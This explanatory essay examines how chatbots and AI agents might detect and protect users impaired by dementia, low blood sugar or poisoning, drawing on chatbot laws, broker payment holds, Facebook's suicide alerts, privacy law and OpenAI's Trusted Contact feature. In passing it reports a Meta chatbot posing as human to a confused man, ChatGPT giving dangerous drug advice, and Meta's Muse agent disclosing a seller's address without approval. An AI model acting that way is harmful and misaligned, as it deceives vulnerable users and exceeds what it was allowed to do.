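Where a company puts its chatbot also matters. Alison Lee, a former researcher in Meta's Responsible AI division, told Reuters that people have learned to treat their direct messages as personal, so a chatbot there seems more human. Big sis Billie appeared in Wongbandue's inbox just above his family and his friends in Thailand. Moving chatbots to a separate part of the app would help some confused users and barely inconvenience other users.

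### Disclosure laws and age checks

Twelve US states have passed companion chatbot laws, nine of which take effect in 2027, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). All 12 laws require providers to disclose clearly that the user is talking to an AI. Meta could argue that it had done so, since the chat had a notice and a label. Washington's law would have dealt with the problem more directly, because it requires providers to prevent chatbots from expressly presenting themselves as human to any user. Several other states require this only for minors. The laws also require providers to detect suicidal statements, but none of the messages Reuters quotes was suicidal.

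To protect children, lawmakers have had to choose between detecting who is vulnerable and protecting everyone. California's Adam's Law, signed in September 2026, lets companies choose whether to determine every user's age or apply the protections for minors to everyone (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). A New York law signed the following month requires providers to give every user the child's version until they have established that the user is an adult (Brinsa, 2026, *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*). The law restricts 12 categories of features, including simulated emotions, personal opinions and the use of something the child confided earlier. Many adults want those features and would have to either prove their age or lose them.

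An age check would also have removed these protections from Wongbandue as soon as he passed it. Tech Policy Press' *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies* (2025) quotes Robert Mahari of Stanford, who worried that lawmakers would rely too much on age checks and neglect vulnerable adults. Protections that barely inconvenience adults, such as Washington's, do not need an age limit.

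### Harms that safe behaviour cannot prevent

Safeguards applied to every user would have helped in some of the earlier cases. Without having to assess either man's state of mind, ChatGPT could have asked the man who ate bromide what he wanted the chloride substitute for, and could have refused to suggest Xanax to Sam Nelson.

In both of those cases, the assistant's own advice was, or may have been, part of the danger. Behaving safely does much less to protect users from a danger that comes from somewhere else. The Reddit tenant's bedroom would have filled with carbon monoxide however honest his chatbot was, and a blood clot causes damage whether or not an assistant confirms payments, so somebody still has to notice those conditions.

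Some universal safeguards also depend on the judgment that the user has lost. Asking "Are you sure?" helps someone who has typed an extra zero, but it works poorly for someone who is unaware of their own impairment, and Wongbandue would presumably have answered "yes" however often he was asked.

### Users who forget the answer

Someone with dementia may accept that a chatbot is an AI and forget it by the evening, so the chatbot has to repeat the fact when it matters. According to Horwitz, New York's disclosure law requires a reminder at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours. A thousand-word exchange could easily end before the second reminder. It would be better to repeat the fact when the user asks again, talks of travelling to meet the chatbot or offers it money.

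Tests of how assistants treat people with dementia or a brain injury therefore need several turns. A single message could make an assistant look better or worse than it is, as happened with the invented man who believed reality was a simulation.

With his family's permission, researchers could send Wongbandue's messages to current models, then send a version in tidy English with the stroke and the confusion removed. They could count how often each model says it is an AI, turns down the meeting and suggests he talk to his wife. The first two counts should be the same for both versions. If a model is more honest with the user who mentions a stroke, its honesty depends on signs of impairment, and it will fail impaired users who show none. In a further round, the user could forget the answer and ask again.

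### How US brokers delay suspicious payments

Since 2018, brokers in the United States have been able to delay suspicious payments under a rule from FINRA, the non-profit that regulates them with oversight from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA's *2165. Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults* lets a firm temporarily hold a payment or trade if it reasonably believes that somebody is financially exploiting the customer, has done so or will try to. The rule covers everyone aged 65 or over, as well as younger adults if the firm reasonably believes that a mental or physical impairment leaves them unable to protect their own interests.

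The firm must start an internal review immediately. Within two business days, it must tell everyone authorised to use the account, as well as the customer's trusted contact, a person the customer has named for such situations. It can leave out anyone it suspects of the exploitation. A designated employee in a supervisory, compliance or legal role must make the decision, and the firm must keep records. Firms do not have to place holds, and the rule only protects those that do from breaching certain other FINRA rules.

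| Stage | Business days added | Total | What the firm needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hold | 15 | 15 | A reasonable belief that exploitation is involved |
| First extension | 10 | 25 | An internal review that supports the belief |
| Second extension | 30 | 55 | A report to a state regulator, agency or court |
| Proposed further extensions | 3 × 30 | 145 | Continued belief, and no answer from the authority despite follow-up |

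For an older customer, the firm needs only the person's age, which it has on file, and grounds to suspect exploitation, which may show up in the account. This is much easier than detecting impairment from conversation. But the rule does not apply to a manic 30-year-old who sells all his shares to act on a revelation if nobody is exploiting him, even if his condition is obvious.

### Do the holds work?

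The evidence on holds is mostly opinion. FINRA reviewed its protections for older customers and called them helpful and effective, based on feedback from the people and organisations involved. It then widened the rule in 2022 to cover trades as well as payments. Such feedback can show that firms find holds useful, but it is weak evidence of how much money holds save.

The problems are easier to document. In FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02*, published for comment in early 2026, firms report that investigators have often not finished when the 55 days run out, and that some never answer requests for an update. The notice cites a 2024 survey in which 42% of investors said they had named a trusted contact, up from 38% in 2021. If a firm becomes suspicious about one of the others, it usually has no trusted contact to call.

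In August 2026, FINRA (2026) asked the SEC to approve the longer holds in the table and a new rule allowing a firm to delay a transaction for up to 10 business days, for customers of any age, when it reasonably suspects fraud. The new rule would make the safeguard nearly universal, since a firm would no longer have to consider the customer's age or impairment, only whether the transaction was suspicious.

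The securities industry supports parts of this but has objections. InvestmentNews' *American Securities Association urges tweaks to FINRA elder‑fraud proposal* (2026) reports that a trade group warned long holds could lock older people out of their accounts. The worry is fair, because 145 business days is 29 weeks. Another industry group, SIFMA (2026), objected to an earlier draft that would have required firms to notify trusted contacts even when the customer showed no sign of vulnerability. NASAA (2026), which represents state regulators, asked for clearer guidance on what counts as a reasonable belief.

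### Delays for an assistant that can act

Some assistants can already act for their users. Bot Mutiny's *Man Sues Meta After Muse AI Agent Linked Pages Disabled* (2026) mentions a *Guardian* report that Muse, Meta's AI agent, gave a buyer a seller's home address without the seller's approval. A confirmation step would have prevented this, and users with unimpaired judgment may want one too.

Bot Mutiny describes a lawsuit that shows how a mistaken block can cost a user money. Joe Thomas, who runs a countertop business in South Carolina, had let a Muse agent run parts of it for several months. When he gave the agent access to his company's Facebook pages, Meta's moderation system reportedly misidentified the agent as a hacker and disabled the pages. Thomas claims he lost at least $25,000 worth of work.

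With costs like these, an assistant cannot delay everything. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the $20,000 payments that users request is the result of fraud or impairment, and that a two-week delay would save the money half the time. Both figures are guesses. The average saving for each delayed payment is:

0.0001 × 0.5 × $20,000 = $1

Few people would wait two weeks to save a dollar. If something about the payment raises the chance of a loss to one in 100, the average saving rises to $100, and a delay may be worth it. A safeguard for every large payment therefore has to burden the user very little, such as a plain summary to confirm or an hour in which the user can cancel. Longer delays need some reason for suspicion, as they do under the FINRA rule, but the reason can come from the payment rather than the user's state of mind, such as a first payment to a stranger the user met online last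 week.

How much a delay helps also depends on the impairment. Low blood sugar or drunkenness has usually passed by the next morning, so an overnight delay lets the person decide again with a clear head. It would probably help someone with dementia less, because they will be just as impaired in the morning, unless someone else uses the time to intervene. Wongbandue's family delayed him from the morning until 8.45 pm, and he was still determined to go. Because a delay alone may not be enough, the brokers' rule combines the hold with a call to a trusted contact, an idea that ChatGPT has since adopted in another form.

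An assistant also has less power than a broker, who controls the account and can stop money from leaving it. The assistant can only delay its own part, and the user can still open a banking app or buy a train ticket at the station. A delay can also do harm when the request is urgent. An assistant should send a message asking for help, book a taxi to hospital or order insulin at once, even if the user seems confused, because a confused user may need those things most.

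## Facebook's suicide alerts, police visits and privacy law

Since 2017, Facebook's software has scanned users' posts for signs that the writer may be about to attempt suicide, and its staff have sent the police to some users' homes. This is a much stronger step than phoning someone the customer has named, as a broker who suspects fraud can do. Facebook's system is the clearest precedent for large-scale monitoring of ordinary messages for danger. It mostly finds people who express distress, though, and someone with an unrecognized condition may not know that anything is wrong.

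### From a post to a police visit

Facebook introduced live video in 2016, and dozens of users broadcast suicide attempts on it, according to Marks's *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prediction*. The company began using software to look for suicidal posts in the United States in March 2017. That November, *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (Rosen, 2017) announced that Facebook would expand the software to other countries, but not to the European Union for now. The software examined posts, the comments under them and live video. Marks suspects that it may also examine private messages, because Mark Zuckerberg has said that Facebook scans those automatically. Zuckerberg's statement doesn't show that Facebook scans them for suicidal intent, however.

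The engineers first tried a list of worrying words and phrases, which flagged far too many remarks like "I have so much homework I want to kill myself". *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* (Card, 2018) reports that they then trained software on example posts, but they had few real examples and an enormous number of ordinary posts, most of which were too unlike the real ones to be much use in training. They got better results with a smaller set of counterexamples made up of posts that users had reported as suicidal and trained reviewers had judged harmless.

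The software scores a post by how closely its text and comments resemble earlier confirmed cases. The comment "Tell me where you are" suggests more urgency than "I'm here for you". A second program combines these scores with the day and time, since suicidal thoughts are common in the early morning and on Sundays. This program is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each post gets a rating between 0 and 1, according to Business Insider's *Inside Facebook's suicide algorithm* (2019).

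If the rating is high enough, a content moderator reads the post without seeing the user's name. Posts that suggest imminent danger go to a specialist team that can see more about the user. Some of its members have worked in law enforcement or on suicide hotlines. Facebook may then show the user a helpline number or, in the most serious cases, ask the emergency services for a welfare check, a visit to see whether the person is safe. When Marks asked what criteria the staff use to decide on a police visit, a spokeswoman described the staff's backgrounds and training.

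An assistant would have less evidence than Facebook that a user is at risk of suicide. Facebook's engineers describe reports and comments from friends and family as their strongest signal, which a private chat with an assistant lacks.

### What Facebook has counted

Rosen reported over 100 welfare checks in a month, and Card reported over 1,000 by September 2018. Two months later, Facebook's head of safety put the number at 3,500 for the previous year, or about ten a day, according to MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018). The last two figures are hard to reconcile unless Card's "over 1,000" was very imprecise. All three figures exclude checks prompted by another user's report.

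Facebook has not published the system's sensitivity or its positive predictive value, and it could hardly calculate either. Its spokeswoman told Marks that "most of the time we do not know the outcome" of a welfare check, because first responders usually keep it confidential. She declined to give details of how the company tests accuracy. The 3,500 figure therefore counts people whom responders reached, and nobody outside the company can tell how many of them were in danger. Marks adds that Facebook trained the software on its reviewers' decisions rather than on actual suicides, so it may have learned to predict what reviewers find alarming.

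National figures put some limits on what the system can have achieved. Marks cites estimates that 9.8 million American adults seriously considered suicide in 2015 and about 1.4 million attempted it. Even if all 3,500 checks had reached American adults about to attempt suicide, they would have covered only 0.25% of a year's attempts. The estimates also show how hard it is to predict an attempt, since even a perfect detector of serious suicidal thoughts would be right about an attempt that year in only about one case in seven (1.4 ÷ 9.8).

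Meta still runs the system. Its *Suicide prevention* describes much the same process on Facebook and Instagram "in many countries", including human review and welfare checks. Software has also become the main source of alerts. *An important step towards better protecting our community in Europe* (Mosseri, 2020) reports that software found more than 80% of the US accounts that staff passed to local organisations or emergency services between August and October 2020.

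### Objections and replies

Users never meaningfully agreed to Facebook's scanning for suicide risk. A Facebook representative told Business Insider that people opt in by using Facebook, and there was no way to opt out. Celedonia, Corrales Compagnucci and colleagues argue in *Legal, ethical, and wider implications of suicide risk detection systems* (2021) that most users do not appear to know about the scanning and so cannot have consented to it. Dan Reidenberg, a suicide prevention expert who helped Facebook set up the programme, defends it by noting that health professionals also override privacy when they think a life is at risk. However, their patients generally know they are talking to a health professional, and US law restricts what the professional may do with the information afterwards.

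Nobody independent has evaluated the system either. Medical researchers who want to predict suicide from patients' records need approval from an ethics board, and they publish their error rates. Facebook consults an internal board only when it chooses to. In *Ethics and artificial intelligence* (Pawson, Muriello and colleagues, 2018), Facebook staff describe the competing values they weighed. Many companies publish less than this, but the paper does not measure the system's accuracy.

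A police visit can also do harm. The Ringer's *The New Era of Suicide Prevention* (2017) describes Alicia Raimundo, who posted song lyrics and then found police at her hotel room in New York. They took away her sharp objects and stayed for two hours, although she was not in crisis. An acquaintance had reported her, but software could make the same mistake. *The New York Times* examined four police reports on Facebook's alerts and found that the programme did not always work as intended, according to Advisory Board (2019). Business Insider describes one of these cases, in which police took a person to hospital for a mental health evaluation although the person insisted they were not suicidal.

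That case is hard to judge because a suicidal person might say the same thing. A person with low blood sugar would probably also insist they were fine.

Marks describes several people whom US police shot after somebody asked for help on their behalf. In January 2018, an officer fired 13 shots into a minivan and killed John Albers, a high school student who had reportedly threatened suicide on a video call. None of the cases began with Facebook's software, and Marks doesn't say how often such shootings happen, so the cases show only that police visits can be fatal. The danger may be greater for somebody with delirium, who might not understand an officer's orders. An ambulance would usually be a better choice for a suspected physical illness.

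People who know they are being watched may also stop talking. Marks notes that patients already hide suicidal thoughts from doctors because they fear being hospitalised against their will. Mental Health Today's *Facebook 'robot' moderators deployed on suicide watch* describes an earlier app that monitored people's tweets without their knowledge and alerted their followers. It felt like surveillance to many people with mental health difficulties. It is unknown whether Facebook's users have become more guarded. A person who is unaware of an impairment cannot hide it on purpose, but someone with epilepsy who fears losing their driving licence could stop mentioning seizures to an AI assistant, or stop using it.

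Facebook's main reply is that it would rather err on the side of getting help to people quickly. Kyle McGregor, a medical ethicist at New York University, told Business Insider that preventing even one or two more suicides would be worth it. That argument depends on how many deaths the police visits prevent and how much harm they do, and Facebook has not published figures for either.

### Why the system stopped at the EU's border

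Facebook seems to have kept the system out of the EU because it expected that using it there would break the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Business Insider and Celedonia and colleagues both describe the system as banned in the EU, but Mosseri describes continuing talks with regulators rather than a ruling against the company.

Since November 2020, Facebook and Instagram have used part of the system in the EU. The software can make a post harder to find, or delete it if it very clearly breaks the rules, but it cannot send the post to a human reviewer. People trained to respond therefore see the post only if another user reports it. The Financial Gazette reports that Instagram's European policy director gave reporters the reason for this limit. A reviewer who decides whether somebody needs help might be making a "mental health assessment", which would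 bring in the GDPR's stricter rules for health data.

The United Kingdom kept nearly the same law when it left the EU, yet the full system has operated there since April 2022, after talks with the health department and the data protection regulator. A specific provision in British law for safeguarding people at risk may have helped. Whether such a system can operate therefore depends a good deal on national law and on what a regulator will accept, as well as on the GDPR's general rules.

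### Health information that nobody disclosed

The GDPR prohibits companies from processing data about a person's health unless an exception applies. The EU's Court of Justice has read this protection broadly. In August 2022 it considered a Lithuanian law that put officials' declarations of interests online, including their partners' names. Because a partner's name could reveal an official's sexual orientation, the court held that the special protection covers data that reveal a sensitive fact only indirectly. In October 2024 it treated online orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data, even though a customer might be buying them for somebody else. A score for "possible confusion" would almost certainly count as health data too.

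One exception is explicit consent, which a company would have to get while the user's mind was clear. Another covers a person's vital interests when that person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. This fits an assistant that gives an ambulance crew the details of a user who has stopped making sense, but continuous scanning much less well, because finding that user would mean analysing millions of healthy people who are capable of consenting.

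The United States has no general equivalent. Its health privacy law, HIPAA, covers hospitals, insurers and similar organisations, and Celedonia and colleagues point out that social media companies usually fall outside it. The same would be true of most general-purpose assistants. Washington State's My Health My Data Act of 2023 fills part of this gap. It expressly covers health information that a company infers from other data, for instance with machine learning. A company needs consent to collect such information, unless it needs the information to provide a service the person has requested. It usually needs separate consent to share the information and a signed authorisation to sell it. Residents can sue companies that violate the law.

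When an assistant replies to a muddled message by asking whether the user feels well, the company can plausibly argue that the question is part of the service the user requested. That argument would be much weaker for a hidden classifier that rates the user's mental state for the company's records.

### Vulnerability and emotion in the EU's AI Act

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a way that is likely to cause significant harm. The ban could protect somebody with dementia from a manipulative chatbot. It may not protect a man whose blood sugar is low for an hour, because EU law usually treats disability as long-term. The ban also doesn't require companies to look for vulnerable users.

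The EU AI Act's rules on emotion recognition cover systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or the rhythm of someone's typing. They don't cover a system that analyzes only the words a person uses. A system that detects confusion from the voice might also fall outside the rules, because confusion is not obviously an emotion and the Act's recitals exclude physical states such as pain and fatigue. If the system also inferred fear or agitation from the voice, the rules would probably apply. Employers and schools could then use it only for medical or safety reasons, and elsewhere it would count as high-risk, with duties such as testing, documentation and human oversight. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties for systems of this type until as late as December 2027.

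### When screening software becomes a medical device

Under US law, software can be a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease or other condition. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges intent mainly by the maker's claims but can consider other evidence. A telephone agent designed to detect confusion after cancer treatment fits the definition quite well. A general-purpose assistant that suggests eating something when a user with diabetes stops making sense probably does not, unless its maker advertises it as a way to detect low blood sugar.

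Congress exempted software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease, but that exemption would not cover a stroke detector. It also exempted software that advises health professionals and lets them check the reasons for its advice. An assistant that warns the patient directly cannot use that exemption.

In September 2021 Facebook added a note to its descriptions of the suicide system saying that the algorithms are "not intended to diagnose or treat" any condition. The wording closely follows the legal definition of a medical device. A similar disclaimer would help a company whose assistant monitored users for impairment, but it might not be enough if the design and marketing suggested otherwise. The rules also give companies a reason not to test their detectors and publicise the accuracy, since a company that does so is more likely to need the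 FDA's approval than one that runs an untested detector and claims nothing.

### What Canadian regulators found about ChatGPT

In May 2026 four Canadian regulators published *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026), the results of a three-year investigation into how OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The investigation was not about how OpenAI monitors conversations for safety, but it is one of the most detailed official examinations of what a company may do with people's chats.

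The regulators accepted that OpenAI had a legitimate reason to train its models on some users' conversations, and that its precautions, such as separating the chats from users' accounts, kept the privacy risk proportionate. But the federal, Alberta and British Columbia offices found that the company had needed express consent, because the chats could include sensitive information and users would not have expected this use. OpenAI had relied on a notice, shown once when users created an account, that warned them not to share sensitive information. People who used ChatGPT without an account saw it only after sending their first message.

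OpenAI pointed out that hardly any Canadian users had opted out by October 2023. The regulators were unconvinced, because people who don't know about a practice won't look for the setting that stops it. Until April 2024, users who opted out also lost their chat history. As with Facebook, outsiders could not fully check the company's precautions. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada reported that OpenAI did not grant the investigators' request to examine its systems.

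The offices reached different conclusions about OpenAI's current practices. The federal office now accepts implied consent for training on chats, because the public understands AI better and OpenAI has a new tool for removing names and other identifiers. Alberta and British Columbia consider the complaint unresolved, mainly because OpenAI trained its models on material from the web without consent. Quebec's regulator found the notice adequate for account holders but said the law required ChatGPT to default to its most private settings, with training on chats switched off. OpenAI disagreed with most of the findings but promised further changes, including an earlier notice for people without accounts (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026)).

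An impairment detector would be harder to justify under the same reasoning. OpenAI's precautions separated what people wrote from their identities, but a detector that has to warn a particular user, or compare them with their own baseline, must link the two. A single notice at sign-up would probably not be enough for that, and the user might have forgotten it by the time it mattered.

### Reply, label or human reader

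How much privacy users lose depends heavily on what happens after an assistant detects a possible problem. Suppose a man who takes insulin sends increasingly muddled messages late at night.

The assistant could ask whether he has checked his blood sugar, and tell him to eat something sugary and phone somebody, without creating a score or saving a note to its memory. This design is the easiest to justify under all of these laws because it uses only what he has already typed, and only to answer him. But the assistant could not compare tonight with last week or find out whether he recovered, and the company would not learn how often such warnings are wrong. Some data would also still be stored, because his chat history would normally contain the question.

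With a separate classifier, the company could log a label such as "possible impairment" with the time and a score. These logs would provide a personal baseline, which might reveal a slow change like the one bromide caused over weeks. The company could also study its false alarms if it could find out what had happened to some of the users. However, the logs would be a new health record, and most of its entries would be wrong. At the Copenhagen stroke software's error rates, a service with 100 million conversations a day that kept labels for 30 days would hold about 12.6 million false ones at any time. Facebook kept its low suicide scores for 30 days and would not tell Business Insider how long it kept the high ones. A company could instead keep the labels on the user's own device, or keep only daily totals, though totals cannot provide a personal baseline.

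Passing the conversation to a human reviewer, as OpenAI already does in some cases, would reduce privacy the most. A reviewer can recognize that muddled messages are dialogue for a novel, or call an ambulance if the user seems ill. But the reviewer would mostly read the chats of people who are well, and those chats might discuss an affair, a debt or a legal problem. Removing the user's name helps only a little because, as a privacy analyst told Business Insider, the content often shows who wrote it.

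Once a record exists, the company may not be able to keep it private, because courts can demand it. In May 2025 a US judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had deleted themselves. A label reading "possible impairment, 11.40 pm" could turn up in a lawsuit over a car crash or a custody dispute, where it would look like stronger evidence than it is.

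Employers may be able to see conversations on accounts they provide, and could learn about an employee's illness before the employee does. Reidenberg argues that US disability law already forbids discrimination on such grounds, but an employee who never hears about the label would struggle to prove that it was why they were denied a promotion. Insurers pose a more distant risk. Marks warns that companies could pass such data to brokers and advertisers, and US life insurers can generally take an applicant's health into account. Washington State's rules on selling health data would make such transfers harder, at least for data about the state's residents.

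An abusive relative might not need access to the company's records. Someone who reads his partner's phone could find the assistant's remark that she seems confused and use it to persuade her, her doctor or a court that her judgment can't be trusted. Calling the relative would do even more damage. So even an assistant that only replies to the user should be careful with its wording. "Have you eaten this evening?" gives a snooping partner much less to use than "You seem confused", and it is also more useful to someone with low blood sugar.

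## ChatGPT's Trusted Contact and the choice of response

A carefully worded question protects the user's privacy, but it doesn't help if the user can no longer act on it, and then someone else has to know. The user is probably the best judge of who that should be, as long as they choose while their mind is clear. Since 7 May 2026, ChatGPT has let users make that choice through its Trusted Contact feature.

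### From a flag to a text message

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult user name one other adult in the settings. That person receives an invitation explaining the role, and the feature becomes active only if they accept within a week. If OpenAI's software then detects that the user may be talking about self-harm in a way that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, encourages the user to get in touch with them first and suggests opening lines. A small team of trained reviewers then assesses the situation, ideally in under an hour. If the reviewers also think the user may be in serious danger, ChatGPT sends the contact a short message by email, by text or in the app.

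The message gives only the general reason and asks the contact to check in, without quoting the chat. OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* includes a sample message, which says that the software can be wrong and that the contact is not responsible for keeping the user safe. The page now describes the trigger as talk of suicide and says the feature is "not an emergency service". The feature is not available in business and university workspaces.

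Many users may not know that Trusted Contact exists. According to NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), OpenAI reported "good adoption" but gave no number. The reporter and her editor both used ChatGPT and had never seen the feature mentioned. A colleague who opened a new account didn't see it either, and when she asked about it in voice mode, ChatGPT suggested that she was thinking of another app. Voice mode doesn't have the feature yet, although slurred speech would be easiest to notice there.

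Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that ChatGPT should ideally offer the feature to everyone before any emergency. In focus groups run by the non-profit Now Matters Now, people who had lived with suicidal thoughts similarly said they wanted to choose somebody in advance, "while they were thinking clearly". This argument is at least as strong for people whose illness impairs their judgment, since they may not realise later that they need somebody.

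### Could it cover confusion and poisoning?

Trusted Contact covers only self-harm. Sam Nelson told ChatGPT that he had taken a dangerous mixture and felt sick, but he was asking how to feel better, so his messages would probably not have triggered an alert for suicidal talk. Wongbandue told Meta's chatbot that he was confused, which would not have triggered one either.

Extending the feature would be hard, partly because of the hour allowed for review. Low blood sugar can develop in minutes, and sedatives can stop someone's breathing before a reviewer reaches their case. After the review, the contact still has to see the message and reach the user, and they may not do either if it arrives at three in the morning.

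A reviewer would also have less evidence than when somebody writes about suicide, where the words are most of the evidence. The words of somebody with low blood sugar are only a by-product of the condition, and a reviewer cannot measure glucose or look at a drooping face.

Finding 630 strokes a day would also mean reviewing false alarms, about 419,000 a day by the earlier estimate for stroke software on a large service. If each took five minutes to review, that would take 35,000 hours a day, or about 4,400 people working eight-hour shifts.

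A better extension might leave out the reviewers and let users with a known condition write their own rule. A woman with type 1 diabetes who no longer feels her lows could tell her assistant to ask for a glucose reading if her messages stop making sense, and to text her sister if she can't give one within ten minutes. Suppose that one in 200 of her conversations happens during a serious low, and that the assistant catches 60% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest:

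PPV = (0.6 × 0.005) ÷ (0.6 × 0.005 + 0.005 × 0.995) ≈ 38%

That is fewer than two false alarms for each true one, and she has agreed to them. These figures are guesses, but her base rate must be far higher than the general public's. The advance notice lets a user who is well cancel a mistaken alert, but it also lets a user with low blood sugar cancel a true one because she is sure that she is fine. Asking for a blood sugar reading also makes it harder to cancel a true alert by mistake.

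None of this helps people with an unrecognized condition, because they had no reason to write a rule. For them, a contact could agree to a vaguer message, such as "Sam may be unwell, please ring him". A phone call takes five minutes, and relatives can often hear that something is wrong. But people tend to choose someone they live with, and the contact may be breathing it too if the cause is carbon monoxide.

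### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

Before launching the feature, OpenAI estimated how many users it might concern. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares correspond to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people, some of whom may belong to both groups.

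To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like, asked outside mental health experts to review its definitions, and applied them to real ChatGPT traffic. It calls the results an initial analysis that may change materially, and warns that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement have a large effect on the estimates.

That effect can be larger than it seems. Suppose 0.04% of users showed signs of psychosis or mania, and the software caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 0.04% of everyone else. It would flag 0.032% + 0.04% = 0.072% of users, which rounds to OpenAI's figure. OpenAI did not publish the sensitivity or false positive rate behind its estimates, or explain whether it had corrected for false alarms. The true share could be about half of what OpenAI reported, or higher than reported if the software misses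 many cases.

The estimates also cannot distinguish mental illness from physical conditions with similar symptoms. The man who ate bromide believed that his neighbour was poisoning him, and if he had told ChatGPT this, he could have been counted in the 0.07%. OpenAI gave no estimate for delirium, low blood sugar or any other physical cause. It does not appear to have updated the figures since, and NPR still relied on them in September 2026.

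### The developers' rules

OpenAI's current rules are in the Model Spec of 29 October 2026, which replaced the guidance that Sam Nelson's parents criticised. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the new spec is based on five values, including harm minimization. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises two others that bear on impaired users. "Human agency" means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and "care" includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected.

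These two values can conflict when the user's own judgment is the problem. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's answer that the model should consider how the user might respond if shown overlooked consequences or given a chance to think more deliberately. For example, the model can point out that the user might regret sending an angry email. But it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". Mowshowitz reads this as letting people be idiots once the model has warned them, and complains that many of the new examples have such obvious answers that they teach the model little about hard cases.

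An acutely impaired user is one of the hard cases. OpenAI's approach relies on the user being able to reflect when prompted, and someone short of oxygen may not be able to. The rule is still a sensible default, since very few people who write angry emails are short of oxygen.

OpenAI has also given a more general reason for deferring to users. *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that if models chose which instructions to obey according to the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale. That is a good reason to keep the company's opinions out of somebody's divorce or religion. It is a much weaker reason against telling someone to check their blood sugar, because almost everyone, whatever their values, wants to avoid hypoglycaemia.

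The version from a year earlier included sample replies for possible delusions and mania. In one example (OpenAI, 2025), a user felt incredible after two nights without sleep and wanted the cheapest flight to Iceland the next day. In the approved reply, the assistant listed no flights, noted the lack of sleep, and suggested rest and a talk with a professional or a loved one. In another, a user was stressed because newscasters seemed to be reading his thoughts. The assistant told him that this feeling can be a symptom of stress and suggested talking to a clinician or someone he trusted.

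The advice to rest is good, but neither reply asked about drugs, medicines or fever. OpenAI published a longer example in which a terrified user believed that aircraft were stealing his thoughts. ChatGPT answered with breathing exercises, an explanation based on stress and anxiety, and a list of people to talk to. The list mentioned a doctor last, and only "if these thoughts keep scaring you". A user with an infection or bromide poisoning could follow all of this advice and get worse.

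Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Anthropic's AI model, Claude, should think and behave. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to care about users' long-term wellbeing as well as their immediate wishes, without being paternalistic. If somebody wants to do something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally lean towards respecting their choice. But whenever a life is at risk, Claude should at least give basic safety information or refer the user to the emergency services, even if the business that deploys it has given it a narrower job. That rule suits the case of a poisoned user well, provided Claude notices the danger.

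Most of the industry's other measures address suicide. Anthropic and Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots, show users a helpline when their software detects talk of suicide or self-harm. ChatGPT also suggests breaks during long sessions, which might help users who are losing sleep.

Written rules don't guarantee behaviour, as the lawsuits over GPT-4o suggest. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes that OpenAI admits its released models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

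### From a question to an ambulance

An assistant that suspects impairment has a range of responses, and each calls for a different amount of evidence. Suppose, as in the case of the poisoned tenant, that a true emergency has a 2% chance of killing the user and that a death counts as a loss of $5 million. If a response always prevents the death, it is worth $100,000 when the suspicion is right. It breaks even when:

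Chance of an emergency = cost of a false alarm ÷ ($100,000 + cost of a false alarm)

The table lists seven responses from the least to the most intrusive. The costs are rough guesses.

| Response | Evidence needed | Cost if the user is well | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a plain question | One detail that doesn't fit | A moment's irritation ($1) | 1 in 100,000 |
| Suggest a check | A possible cause that the user can test for | A few minutes ($5) | 1 in 20,000 |
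| Urge the user to fetch another person | Muddled answers, or a check the user can't manage alone | Embarrassment and two people's time ($20) | 1 in 5,000 |
| Urge an emergency call | Facts or symptoms that suggest danger to life | A wasted call-out ($1,000) | 1 in 100 |
| Withhold help with a risky act | Likely harm that the user could not undo | Whatever the delay costs | Depends on the act |
| Notify a chosen contact | Earlier consent, and a user who isn't acting on advice | A frightened relative and some lost trust ($200) | 1 in 500 |
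| Call the emergency services | Danger to life, a known address and a user who can't or won't call | A needless ambulance or police visit, and lasting distrust ($10,000) | 1 in 11 |

An assistant should ask users whether they feel well only when something in the conversation is odd. Taken literally, the top row would have it ask everybody, because the guess for strokes alone was one in 100,000. But that calculation leaves out repetition, and a user who has dismissed the same question fifty times will dismiss it again on the day it matters. Asking doesn't protect the user by itself, but the answer can justify a stronger step or rule one out.

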